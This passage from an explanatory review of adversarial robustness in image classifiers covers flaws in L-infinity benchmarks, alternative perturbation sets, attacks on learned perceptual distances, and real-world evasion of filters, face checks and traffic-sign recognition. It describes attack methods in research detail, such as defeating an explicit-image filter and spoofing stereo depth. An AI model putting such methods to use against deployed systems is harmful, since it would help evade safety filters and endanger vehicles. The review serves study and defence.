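Bartoldson and colleagues reached a similar limit by a different route. They trained more than 200 combinations of network and dataset against the cube and fitted formulas that predict a network's loss from its size and its training data. With flawless synthetic training images, their main formula becomes

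$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{M^{\beta}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $M$ is the number of training images. Larger networks and more data shrink the first two terms, but $E$ remains. The fitted value of $E$ is 0.48, which their conversion from loss to accuracy turns into about 90%. By this estimate, reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

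The agreement between the two figures is less striking than it looks. A second formula fitted to the same experiments gives an $E$ of 0.52, which converts to about 87% in the same way. Both limits are extrapolations, since the best model trained in the experiments scored 73.71%. The fitted $E$ also includes any error that this kind of network and training can't remove, whatever the cause, so a plateau at 90% doesn't show that the remaining tenth of the images are invalid. The study of human raters tests that more directly.

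### What the raters could not settle

The figure of 727 is rough because it rests on only three raters, all from one research team, who knew that the images had been attacked. With so few votes per image, a single confident answer could decide whether an image counted as valid. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge the small number of raters and published some of the images as an online quiz so that others could add to the estimate. Still, a larger study seems unlikely to bring the figure close to zero, since every rater did at least 21% worse on the attacked images than on the clean ones.

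The raters also looked only at images that the model got wrong. When AutoAttack fails to change the model's answer, the original label is treated as still correct. Nobody checked whether people would agree with that label for the 7,371 images the model got right, or tried to change the true labels of those images while keeping the model's answer the same, as Jacobsen and colleagues had done with digits. The study therefore counts cases where the benchmark may understate the model's robustness, but omits invariance errors, which lead the benchmark to overstate it.

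### Why attacks on better models fool people more

An attack on an ordinary network can succeed by adding noise that people ignore. Robust training makes a network insensitive to much of this noise, so the attacker has to alter features that people also use.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, attacked networks of a single design, some with ordinary training and others with adversarial training under L2. Participants recruited online saw each attacked photograph for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine animal categories. At an L2 budget of 30, attacks on the ordinary network hardly affected their answers. But when the attacks came from a network trained at an L2 budget of 3, participants chose a category other than the original about 90% of the time. When these attacks aimed at a particular category, participants chose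 it 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. Viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on very short glimpses.

Changes with an L2 length of 30 don't fit inside the standard cubes. The photographs have 150,528 values, so the typical change is about 20 grey levels per value, and at least one value must change by that much. The effect was weaker at an L2 budget of 9, but people still chose the attacker's category more than 10% of the time. A change of that length can fit inside a cube of 8/255, whose corners are 12.2 from the original photograph, but not inside the ImageNet cube of 4/255, whose corners are 6.1 away. Gaziv and colleagues also made L-infinity versions of their targeted attacks and thought the effects looked comparable, but they judged those images only by eye.

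A later example does stay within 8/255. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, re-examined an attack that had apparently broken a defence for CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The attack's code started each of its 20 rounds from the previous round's output and allowed another eight grey levels each time, so changes could reach 160 grey levels. When Fort kept the attack inside the cube, some of the images that fooled the defence also changed class for people. He showed two of them to a lecture audience, with a short list of classes to choose from. Like the model, most of the audience took a house for a road and a sea for a mountain.

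Two images chosen by the speaker can show that such cases exist, but not how common they are. The short list of classes is another weakness. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) found that agreement between people and networks on adversarial images depended heavily on the answer options and on which images the researchers selected. Agreement fell to near chance when the researchers controlled for such factors. People seemed to be guessing from superficial features such as colour, and a sea could plausibly pass for a mountain this way if the list offered few alternatives. This objection is weaker against Gaziv and colleagues, because their participants had the same nine options for the ordinary network's attacks and were hardly affected by them.

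Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that small adversarial changes bias people's judgements in the same direction as the networks' answers. This bias is weak evidence that a label has become invalid, because people can lean slightly towards "cat" and still call the picture a dog.

If attacks on more robust models do change the true label of more images, the share of invalid images at 8/255 should rise as models improve. A budget that was small enough for testing the weak models of 2017 may then be too large for the best current ones. The 90.46% estimate for people comes from attacks on one model and could be lower for attacks on a stronger one.

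### Robust models beyond the cube

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether models trained to resist the cube divide images into classes much as people do. They studied four ImageNet models, all trained against L-infinity changes of up to 4/255. They used an image-generating network to search for images that two of the models would confidently assign to different classes, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two classes for 1,008 such images, with ten people judging each one.

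The four models matched individual answers between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The majority answer of the other participants matched those same answers 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so people largely agreed about what they saw. Even on images where all ten people agreed, the models did no better than chance.

The average of about 50% follows from the design. Two models classify each image differently, so whichever class a person chooses, one model matches and the other doesn't. It is more informative that none of the four models stood out, because when simulated choices followed one model's predictions, that model matched them about 86% of the time.

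A fairer comparison comes from 17 other robust models that were not used to make the images. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Among these models, those with higher robust accuracy did not tend to agree with people more often.

These results are evidence against treating a good L-infinity score as a sign of human-like vision. They provide little evidence on whether the cube is a good perturbation set, because the images were not small changes to photographs and Reznik and colleagues did not confine them to any cube. A model can classify every image within 4/255 of every natural photograph correctly and still have strange decision boundaries elsewhere. The results also don't show that another set would be better, because every model in the study had been developed for the same L-infinity benchmark.

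### Possible repairs

The simplest fix is a smaller budget. It would preserve more labels, but it would also exclude some changes that fool models and not people, and new scores couldn't be compared with years of results at 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues rated images at only one budget, so their data don't show how much smaller the budget would need to be. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of classes were easier to turn into each other than others, so a single safe budget for all images would have to be small enough for the most easily confused pair.

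Sharif and colleagues suggest giving each image its own budget. This would avoid penalising clear images to accommodate ambiguous ones, but it would require either a reliable way to set thousands of budgets automatically or a person to check every image.

Removing invalid images, as Bartoldson and colleagues did, keeps the familiar budget and attack. But the attacked images depend on the model, so each new model needs a new round of rating. The raters examine only the model's failures, so removal can only raise its score. Even when an attacked image is invalid, the cube around the original photograph may contain another change that fools the model and leaves the label intact. AutoAttack stops working on a photograph once it succeeds, so it would miss such a change. The rescored 79.49% is therefore probably somewhat too high, and the original 73.71% is probably too low.

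Invalid images can also arise in training, where they teach the model to give wrong answers. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that, after the weaker attack used in training, looks like a cross between a horse and a dog. They suggest removing such images, but their best model trained on 500 million examples, far too many for people to check. An automatic filter would have to label these attacked images much more accurately than GPT-4 did.

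For MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues tried data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images so that the training set covers more of the variation within each class. This reduced invariance errors but did not eliminate them. Bartoldson and colleagues would prefer to change the attack so that it produces only valid images, which requires a perturbation set that excludes the directions in which the label changes.

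## Perturbation sets designed to replace the norm balls

Several groups have tried to build perturbation sets that match image content more closely than the norm balls do, so that they include large but harmless changes and exclude damaging ones. Some allow only changes with a particular structure, such as a shift in colour or position. Others limit a distance computed with a neural network or from the training images.

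### Recolouring an image

In *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019), the attacker must apply a single function $f$ to the colour of every pixel:

$$(x_1,\dots,x_n)\;\to\;(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n)).$$

If $f$ turns one dark red pixel light red, it turns every other pixel of that dark red the same light red. Edges and shading mostly survive, so the attacker can move colours further than the cube allows before the result looks odd. $f$ may not move any colour by more than a fixed amount along any axis of the colour space, and it must move similar colours in similar ways.

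The attack, ReColorAdv, places a grid of points in colour space, stores where $f$ sends each point, and interpolates between them. It runs PGD on the grid entries instead of the pixels. After each step it clips every entry to the limit, and it adds a penalty to the loss when neighbouring entries move differently. The main version uses CIELUV, a colour space in which distances roughly match the differences people see.

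An attacker can also combine recolouring with the cube to reach images that neither set contains. If brightness can change by up to 10% and the cube allows a further change of up to 8 grey levels, a pixel value of 200 can rise to 228, compared with 220 from brightening alone and 208 from the cube alone.

Laidlaw and Feizi trained small residual networks on CIFAR-10 against different attacks. The table gives the networks' accuracies in percent. The L-infinity budget is 8/255. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training designed for pixel-by-pixel changes. The spatial attack moves pixels.

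| Training | Clean | Recolouring | L-infinity | Spatial | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Recolouring | 88.7 | 45.8 | 5.7 | 3.6 | 0.2 |
| Spatial | 82.7 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 26.2 | 0.0 |
| L-infinity | 84.8 | 50.6 | 30.6 | 16.0 | 2.2 |
| TRADES | 84.4 | 59.2 | 53.6 | 26.6 | 5.7 |

A network trained against the cube resisted recolouring better than one trained against recolouring itself. Colour changes alone are therefore a weak reason to stop using the cube in training. The results in the last column are more worrying, because even the TRADES network failed on almost every image when the attacker could combine the three kinds of change.

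Recolouring rarely changes an image's correct label, and it is realistic because anyone with a photo editor can do it. It does less well at escaping notice. In the human study by Laidlaw and colleagues, people noticed medium-strength recolouring about as often as L-infinity changes of 8 grey levels.

### Moving pixels instead of changing them

A small movement can take an image out of the cube even faster than a colour change can. Suppose an edge separates black pixels from white ones. Shifting the image by a fraction $s$ of a pixel changes the values along the edge by $255s$ grey levels, so a shift of about 0.03 pixels reaches a limit of 8 levels. A shift of one whole pixel changes them by about 32 times that limit, although hardly anyone would notice it. *ADef* (2018), which describes an attack that deforms images, gives the same reason for not measuring such changes by a norm.

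Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, let the attacker choose a small displacement for every pixel. The new value at each position is a weighted average of the four original pixels nearest to the displaced point. To keep the picture from tearing, the attack minimises a measure of how differently neighbouring pixels move,

$$\sum_{p}\sum_{q\in N(p)}\sqrt{(\Delta u_p-\Delta u_q)^2+(\Delta v_p-\Delta v_q)^2},$$

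where $\Delta u$ and $\Delta v$ are the horizontal and vertical displacements and $N(p)$ is the set of neighbours of pixel $p$. If every pixel moves by the same amount, the sum is zero.

The attack fooled ordinary CIFAR-10 networks on about 99% of images. On two networks trained with PGD against the cube, it succeeded 49% and 32% of the time, roughly twice as often as two pixel-value attacks. Xiao and colleagues also showed 93 people pairs of photographs for two seconds and asked which one looked more realistic. The participants chose the attacked one in 47% of 2,740 trials, close to the 50% expected if the two looked equally real. This supports the claim that the changes are hard to see, though a picture can look realistic and still differ visibly from the original.

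The method trades off distortion against attack success and sets no fixed limit on either, so a tester who wants to use it to measure robust accuracy must add a limit.

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) used a much simpler set in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*. The attacker may rotate the image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about a tenth of its width and height, which is 3 pixels on CIFAR-10. An attack therefore has only three parameters. Gradient methods searched this set poorly because the loss has many local maxima. A grid of 31 angles and 25 shifts has only 775 combinations, so an evaluator can try them all. This gives the exact accuracy for the grid, whereas PGD gives only an upper bound for the cube.

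Accuracy fell from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet. Robustness inside the cube didn't imply robustness to these movements, and combining the two kinds of change lowered accuracy more than either alone. Engstrom and colleagues then trained networks on the worst of ten random movements for each image, which took about six times as long as ordinary training. This training, combined with a majority vote over several randomly moved copies of the test image, raised worst-case ImageNet accuracy to 56%, compared with 34% for a network trained on randomly moved images.

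The set of rotations and shifts includes changes people would notice, such as a 30-degree tilt, but they would still recognise the contents of the photograph. A camera held at an angle produces the same change without any attacker. The set's weakness is that a model can pass the test by learning to handle rotations and shifts while remaining vulnerable to other changes.

### A perturbation set from a neural network's responses

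To avoid listing kinds of change one by one, Laidlaw and colleagues tried to approximate the set of all changes that people can't see. They used LPIPS, the learned distance that had matched their participants' judgements best. To compute it, one runs an image through a convolutional network and records the responses in each layer. At every position in a layer, one scales the list of responses to length one, so that strong responses don't dominate. One then divides by the square root of the layer's width times its height, so that large layers don't dominate either, and joins all the layers into one long vector $\phi(x)$:

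$$\phi(x)=\left(\frac{\hat g_1(x)}{\sqrt{w_1h_1}},\dots,\frac{\hat g_L(x)}{\sqrt{w_Lh_L}}\right),\qquad d(x_1,x_2)=\lVert\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\rVert_2 .$$

The perturbation set contains every image within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the original. This set is an ordinary L2 ball in the space of network responses, but in pixel space it is irregular and need not be convex, and there is no simple formula for projecting a point back onto it.

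Laidlaw and colleagues built two attacks for this set. The first imitates PGD. For a small step, the best direction is proportional to

$$(J^\top J)^{-1}\,\nabla L,$$

where $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss and $J$ records how much each network response changes with each pixel value. The attack therefore moves furthest in directions that raise the loss while barely changing the responses. It approximates both this step and the projection numerically. The second attack, LPA, drops the hard boundary and maximises

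$$L(\tilde x)-\lambda\,\max\bigl(0,\ d(\tilde x,x)-\varepsilon\bigr),$$

adjusting the penalty $\lambda$ until the result lies within the budget. LPA was the stronger of the two.

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) is standard adversarial training with this new perturbation set. For each batch, a faster version of LPA searches for adversarial perturbations, and the network trains on the perturbed images with their original labels. The faster version omits the search over $\lambda$ and the final projection, so some of its images fall slightly outside the budget, which would invalidate a test but does little harm in training. The distance can be computed with a separate, fixed network such as AlexNet or with the network being trained. In the second case, the perturbation set changes as the network learns.

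The next table gives percent accuracy on ImageNet-100 at the middle strengths from the human study. PAT's training used none of the five attacks in the middle columns. The union column covers the same five.

| Training | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | JPEG | Spatial | Recolouring | Union | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| L2 | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
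| PAT, own distance | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 | 2.4 |
| PAT, AlexNet distance | 75.7 | 46.8 | 41.0 | 55.9 | 39.0 | 40.8 | 25.5 | 1.6 |

PAT did about as well as L2 training against attacks on pixel values, and its advantage came from the spatial and colour attacks. On CIFAR-10, PAT with the AlexNet distance reached a union accuracy of 27.8%, compared with 21.4% for training on the most damaging of the individual attacks, and took a quarter of the time. But its clean accuracy was lower, at 71.6% compared with 84.0% for the other method.

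Laidlaw and colleagues explain the result by noting that attacks people notice at similar rates have similar LPIPS distances but very different L2 and L-infinity sizes. An L-infinity budget large enough to cover the spatial attack would also allow overwhelming noise, while a single LPIPS budget can cover both kinds of change at a reasonable size.

LPA still cut the best ImageNet-100 model's accuracy to 2.4%, so PAT does not make a model robust within the perturbation set it trains on. PAT is better evidence for using LPIPS to guide training than for using it as a benchmark, because a test can't rank models that all score close to zero.

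LPIPS also departs from human judgement in predictable ways. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that JPEG compression produced low LPIPS distances despite obvious artefacts. Conversely, *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) found that rotating an image raises its LPIPS distance, although the contents stay the same. A set with a small LPIPS budget therefore tends to exclude the rotations that Engstrom and colleagues tested. It also excludes stickers and patches, which an attacker has no need to hide.

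### Attacks on the distance itself

A learned distance is the output of a neural network, so an attacker can fool it much as they would fool a classifier. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, measured how easily this happens. They used two collections of human judgements, in which people saw a reference picture and two alternatives and chose the alternative closer to the reference. NIGHTS has detailed synthetic pictures that differ in features such as pose, colour and the number of objects. BAPPS has small patches of photographs with distortions such as blur and noise. The attacker changed only the reference picture, by at most 4/255 per value.

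DreamSim is a distance that combines three large vision networks and was trained on the NIGHTS judgements. It matched human judgements 96.2% of the time before the attack and 0.5% after it. Guessing would give 50%, so the attacker controlled the answer almost completely. The table compares DreamSim with distances built to resist attack, in percent.

| Distance | NIGHTS, clean | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS, clean | BAPPS, attacked |
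|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 0.5 | 73.1 | 0.0 |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6 | 16.2 | 72.8 | 7.0 |
| LipSim | 85.1 | 32.8 | 73.1 | 7.0 |
| Robust CLIP | 95.0 | 87.2 | 74.7 | 29.2 |

R-LPIPS is an adversarially trained version of LPIPS, and LipSim is a network with a limit on how fast its output can change. The robust CLIP distance is built from CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. Croce and colleagues adversarially trained CLIP's image encoder on ImageNet against the cube of radius 4/255, then tuned it on NIGHTS. Adversarial training alone raised its agreement with people on clean NIGHTS pictures from 87.2% to 92.3%. They suggest that this training pushes the network to rely on features that mean more to people. If so, the cube is useful for training a similarity measure even though it is a poor measure of similarity itself.

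A perturbation set can wrongly exclude an invisible change if the distance that defines the set gives that change too large a value, or include images that no longer resemble the original if the distance gives a drastic change too small a value. Croce and colleagues demonstrated the second error by altering a plain grey image until its CLIP responses were as close as possible to those of a photograph. The result was meaningless noise with ordinary CLIP, but a recognisable reconstruction of the photograph with the robust version.

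The second error also matters when a content filter compares uploads with known examples. Croce and colleagues built such a filter for explicit images and attacked it at 8/255, knowing the distance but not the stored examples. The attack reduced the share of explicit images that the filter identified from 95.6% to 5.4% when it used DreamSim, and from 92.2% to 75.0% when it used a robust CLIP distance.

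These results partly answer the objection that learned distances are open to attack. Robustness is still low on BAPPS, whose distortions resemble adversarial noise more than the differences in NIGHTS do. The figures also cover only small changes, inside cubes of 4/255 and 8/255. In a separate check, Croce and colleagues found that large enough changes removed all the robustness. A perceptual perturbation set is meant to allow changes well beyond 8/255, where an attacker has far more room to look for errors in the learned distance.

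### Projected displacement

Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, gave up on modelling human vision and asked whether a change moves an image towards another class. Their measure, projected displacement, begins with a sample of training images from every class. For an image $x$, each sampled image $\tilde x$ from a different class defines an unsafe direction, the straight line from $x$ to $\tilde x$. The threat of a change $\delta$ is then

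$$d(x,\delta)=\max_{\tilde x}\ \frac{\max(\langle\delta,u\rangle,\,0)}{\beta\,\lVert\tilde x-x\rVert_2},\qquad u=\frac{\tilde x-x}{\lVert\tilde x-x\rVert_2}.$$

The numerator is the distance the change covers in the unsafe direction, and movement away from $\tilde x$ counts as zero. The denominator scales this by the distance to $\tilde x$, so a step towards a distant image counts for less than an equal step towards a near one. Muthukumar and colleagues set $\beta$ to ½ and sampled 50 images per class, which gives 49,950 unsafe directions for each ImageNet photograph.

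An image with two colour values shows how this differs from the square. Let $x$ be (0.2, 0.3), and suppose the sample contains two images of other classes, A at (0.5, 0.7) and B at (0.7, 0.3). Both are 0.5 away from $x$, so with $\beta$ at ½ the denominator is 0.25 for both. The unsafe directions are (0.6, 0.8) towards A and (1, 0) towards B. The table covers the four corners of the square with a budget of 0.2, and one change outside the square.

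| Change | L-infinity size | Movement towards A | Movement towards B | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 1.12 |
| (0.2, −0.2) | 0.2 | −0.04 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| (−0.2, 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.04 | −0.20 | 0.16 |
| (−0.2, −0.2) | 0.2 | −0.28 | −0.20 | 0 |
| (−0.2, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.80 |

With a threshold of one, the set excludes the first corner but includes the other three and a change twice the size of the square's budget. When $\beta$ is ½, a threat of one means that the change has gone halfway to a sampled image, so the set consists of all images closer to $x$, in L2 distance, than to any sampled image of another class.

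Each sampled image contributes one flat boundary, so the set is convex and an attacker can search it with ordinary PGD. The attacker can bring the first corner back inside by dividing it by its threat, which gives (0.179, 0.179), or by moving it straight back to the nearest allowed point, (0.182, 0.176), on A's boundary. With tens of thousands of boundaries, the second method requires repeated corrections.

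### What projected displacement separates

Muthukumar and colleagues illustrate the measure with a photograph of a rose hip. Noise, motion blur and heavy saturation each changed at least one pixel value by 240 grey levels, and the picture still showed a rose hip. A fourth change turned it into a picture of another class. That change had the same L-infinity size, so any cube that includes the first three changes also includes the fourth.

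They repeated the comparison on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, using common distortions at five levels of severity as the safe changes. For the unsafe changes, they replaced each photograph with one from a different class. Any L-infinity threshold that excluded the replacements also excluded many distortions. Projected displacement and DreamSim could both exclude the replacements and keep most distortions. The two measures usually agreed on which distortions were severe, but some blur and noise had a low projected displacement and a high DreamSim distance. Unlike DreamSim, projected displacement needs neither a large pretrained network nor human judgements, so one could use it for images that people find hard to compare.

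Invalid images inside the usual cube are harder to exclude than a replacement of the whole photograph, and projected displacement with a threshold of one can exclude hardly any of them. A change of at most 8 grey levels per value can cross a boundary only if some sampled image of another class differs from the original by a typical 16 grey levels or less per value, and few pairs of photographs are that alike. The underlying problem is that the sample may not contain the image needed to identify a direction as unsafe. Erasing the ball from the photograph of a tennis ball beside a strawberry changes the label, but the sample is unlikely to contain the same scene without a ball.

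Strong noise raises a similar concern, because its threat can stay low even when it hides the object. The noise points in a nearly random direction, almost at right angles to every line between two photographs. Muthukumar and colleagues judged the contents of such images still recognisable, but they report no test with independent observers.

The set also depends on which images are sampled, how many are sampled per class and the value of $\beta$. Muthukumar and colleagues chose 50 images per class partly because of their computing resources. They prove that an exact version, built from the true boundaries between classes, would never count a correct classifier as vulnerable at a threshold of one. But that version requires the true label of every possible image, and a classifier would be unnecessary if those labels were known. Benchmark organisers could at least make the practical version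 reproducible by publishing the sampled images.

The method can take knowledge about the task into account. For example, it can use an automatic mask around the main object to count only changes to the object itself. In one photograph, this reduced the threat of a background change from 1.4 to zero.

### Testing RobustBench models with a smaller set

Muthukumar and colleagues also retested six ImageNet models from RobustBench, limiting both the L-infinity size and the projected displacement of each change to at most 16/255. The L-infinity limit is four times the usual ImageNet budget, but the displacement limit is strict, because it lets a change move an image only about 3% of the way toward any sampled image.

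| Model | Cube alone | Cube and projected displacement |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 25% | 32% |
| Swin-B | 12% | 21% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 10% | 19% |
| ConvNeXt-B-ConvStem | 9% | 19% |
| ViT-S-ConvStem | 5% | 13% |
| XCiT-L12 | 4% | 17% |

Higher scores were inevitable, because the new set lies wholly inside the cube. XCiT-L12's move from last place to fifth is more interesting. But the attack was the standard AutoAttack for the cube, followed by a projection onto the smaller set. A change that fooled the model before the projection may fail afterwards, even when another change in the smaller set would succeed. Muthukumar and colleagues acknowledge that an attack adapted to the set would often give lower scores. The weaker search may therefore explain some of the improvement, and perhaps XCiT-L12's new position. The masked version and one that accounts for class similarity gave almost the same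 results.

### Comparing scores from different sets

Robust accuracies measured on different perturbation sets can't be compared directly. The L-infinity-trained network on ImageNet-100 had a robust accuracy of 55.7% in the cube, 4.6% under spatial attack and zero under LPA, and none of these figures predicts the others. *From Approximation to Emergence* says that a cube, an L2 ball and a perceptual set can have "very different notions of 'small'".

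Laidlaw and colleagues offer a partial remedy by using human tests to set budgets, so that different kinds of attack are about equally visible. The match was rough: at the middle strengths, the share of image pairs that people called different ranged from 11% for the cube to 42% for recolouring. Because the method relies on visibility as the common standard, it doesn't help set budgets for rotations or stickers, which are meant to be seen.

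Perceptual measures can also disagree with each other. In the 2026 study of image detectors, two attacks of equal strength scored about 0.96 on SSIM, but their LPIPS distances were 0.24 and 0.38. Learned distances may agree better with one another. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, the cap that lowered one attack's median LPIPS distance by 68% lowered DISTS, another learned distance, by 62%.

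Another perturbation set could become a convention, as the cube has, if researchers fixed every part of it. For LPIPS, they would have to fix the network, its weights and the budget. They could not define the distance using each model's own activations, as one form of PAT does, because each model would then face a different perturbation set.

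## How attackers have altered images in deployed systems

Researchers can also choose a perturbation set by considering what real attackers can do. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) surveyed papers that propose defences for security reasons. Nearly all of these papers assumed that the attacker receives a random image from the test data and may change it only within a norm ball. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real attacker who would have to follow these rules.

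### Who needs an unnoticeable change?

They sorted attackers by whether an attacker must start from a given image and by how the final image must look to people who see it.

| What limits the attacker | Example | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| The result must be indistinguishable from a given image | None found | Someone who could compare it with the original |
| The content of a given image must survive | Illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match | Viewers who want to watch it |
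| The input must not look suspicious | A banned person in disguise passing a face-recognition camera | Guards who don't know the person's face |
| The input must carry certain content | Spam in the form of an image | The recipients |
| Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face | Nobody |

Many attackers would benefit from a subtler change, for example by having more time before anyone catches them. But if no invisible change works, they can make a visible one or start from a different image. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the video or film a television screen, because viewers will put up with lower quality.

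Gilmer and colleagues also examined the attacks that defence papers commonly gave as examples, and usually found an easier one that needs no machine learning. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over. A driver who subtly alters a number plate to fool a traffic camera may still get a ticket when a person reviews the photograph, so it makes more sense to hide the plate from people too.

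In the simplest attack, the attacker submits unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. On CIFAR-10, the network that Mądry and colleagues trained against the cube misclassifies 12.7% of clean images, and the ordinary network on RobustBench misclassifies 5.2%. The attack would therefore take about 8 attempts on average against the first network and 19 against the second, so the network that is more robust inside the cube is more vulnerable to this attack.

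Large but harmless changes can also fool a model that does well inside the cube. Gilmer and colleagues reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network to 0% by altering only background pixels, away from the pen strokes. Drawing a straight line across the digit at a random angle also fooled the network, after a median of six attempts.

Gilmer and colleagues describe their cases as sketches, and their failure to find an example in 2018 doesn't prove that none exists. Records of real attacks are better evidence.

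### What criminals have done

Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Stealthy Porn*, searched 4.04 million images from two Chinese social media sites and found 4,353 pornographic advertisements altered to get past automatic filters. About 49% of these contained added noise, 35% had parts covered up, 25% were rotated and 19% were blurred, and many combined several alterations. Viewers could easily see the alterations but still tell what the pictures showed.

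Yuan and colleagues counted only advertisements that had already passed at least one of four widely used detectors. More than a third of these passed all four, but because of this selection, that figure doesn't measure the detectors' general quality.

Yuan and colleagues then looked for nearly invisible changes among the images that had passed every detector, and found none. To check whether their search tool was missing such images, they made 200 with the Carlini–Wagner attack, and the tool detected 196. The advertisers were probably using ordinary image editing. When Yuan and colleagues imitated the advertisers' noise, even their lightest setting had a standard deviation of about 73 grey levels, roughly nine times the standard CIFAR-10 budget.

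The US standards institute NIST (2025) separates attacks by criminals from demonstrations by researchers in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. ID.me, a company that verifies identities for government agencies, recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks or presented deepfakes or pictures of someone else to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently. Prosecutors say that in a later case a man used wigs to get fake driving licences verified as part of a $2.5 million fraud. Such attackers have no original image that their altered version must stay close to.

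NIST also describes a study of a commercial detector for phishing websites, which try to steal passwords by imitating real ones. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation.

Evidence of this kind is biased towards crude attacks, because an invisible change that works may never be discovered. The phishing study, for instance, would have missed any attack that made the detector confidently wrong. The search by Yuan and colleagues is less affected by this bias, but it covers only one kind of advertising on two websites.

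### Demonstrations on signs and vehicles

The best-known attacks on road signs and vehicle cameras come from researchers. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks and points out that academics carried out some of them without malice, and that it isn't clear who would want to repeat them.

In *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, a survey of attacks on vehicle vision, Gupta and Passerone (2026) rate the skill needed to attack a camera as low. Attackers also don't need much access, since a printed patch in the camera's line of sight can be enough. The survey covers stickers on signs, patches on cars and clothing, road marks that resemble dirt, and fake pedestrians shown on electronic displays.

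A sticker lies far outside the usual norm balls. Suppose it covers 20 by 20 pixels of a 224 by 224 photograph and changes each colour value there by half the full range. The change has an L-infinity size of 0.5, an L2 size of about 17 and an L1 size of 600. Croce and Hein's ImageNet budgets for these norms were 4/255, 2 and 255, respectively.

Light can have a similar effect without anyone touching the sign. In one experiment that Gupta and Passerone describe, reflected sunlight made a classifier read a 30 km/h sign as 80 km/h. In another, called GhostStripe, flickering lights left coloured stripes in the camera's image, but people looking at the sign saw nothing unusual. An attack can therefore be invisible to everyone at the scene and still change the recorded image by much more than the cube allows.

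Attacks that fool a research model often fail on a car. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) took published attacks that use stickers to hide signs from recognition systems and tested them on four car models from popular brands. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 had no effect and the other two worked very reliably. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. However, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving.

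Wang and colleagues think a major reason is how these cars store signs. Once a car has detected a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until it has driven past, so an attacker who wants to hide the sign must succeed whenever the car could detect it. If an attack had an independent 90% chance of working on each video frame, it would hide a sign for 20 frames in a row only 12% of the time. A fake sign has to fool the car only once. Robust accuracy is measured on single images, so it can overstate the danger of hiding signs and understate the danger of fake ones.

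Similar experiments have targeted surveillance cameras. *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (Tsui, August 2026) describes security researcher Bill Swearingen's patterns for clothing and car wraps, which can hinder some surveillance algorithms. *Project noRecognition* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the project had tested 31 million patterns, with promising results but significant gaps between simulation and real use.

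### Striped patterns that shift distances

A September 2026 study from the University of Florida and two Japanese universities concerns distance estimates rather than image labels. Many robots, drones and vehicles estimate distance with a stereo camera, which has two lenses side by side. The system finds the same point in both images and measures its shift between them, which is larger for nearer objects. On a repeating pattern, several shifts match about equally well, and if the system picks the wrong one, the object seems nearer or farther than it is.

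Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, used such patterns to make obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer on a commercial stereo camera. In a driving test, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular autonomous driving framework. The attack needed no adversarial machine learning. Neural networks that estimate depth had a similar weakness.

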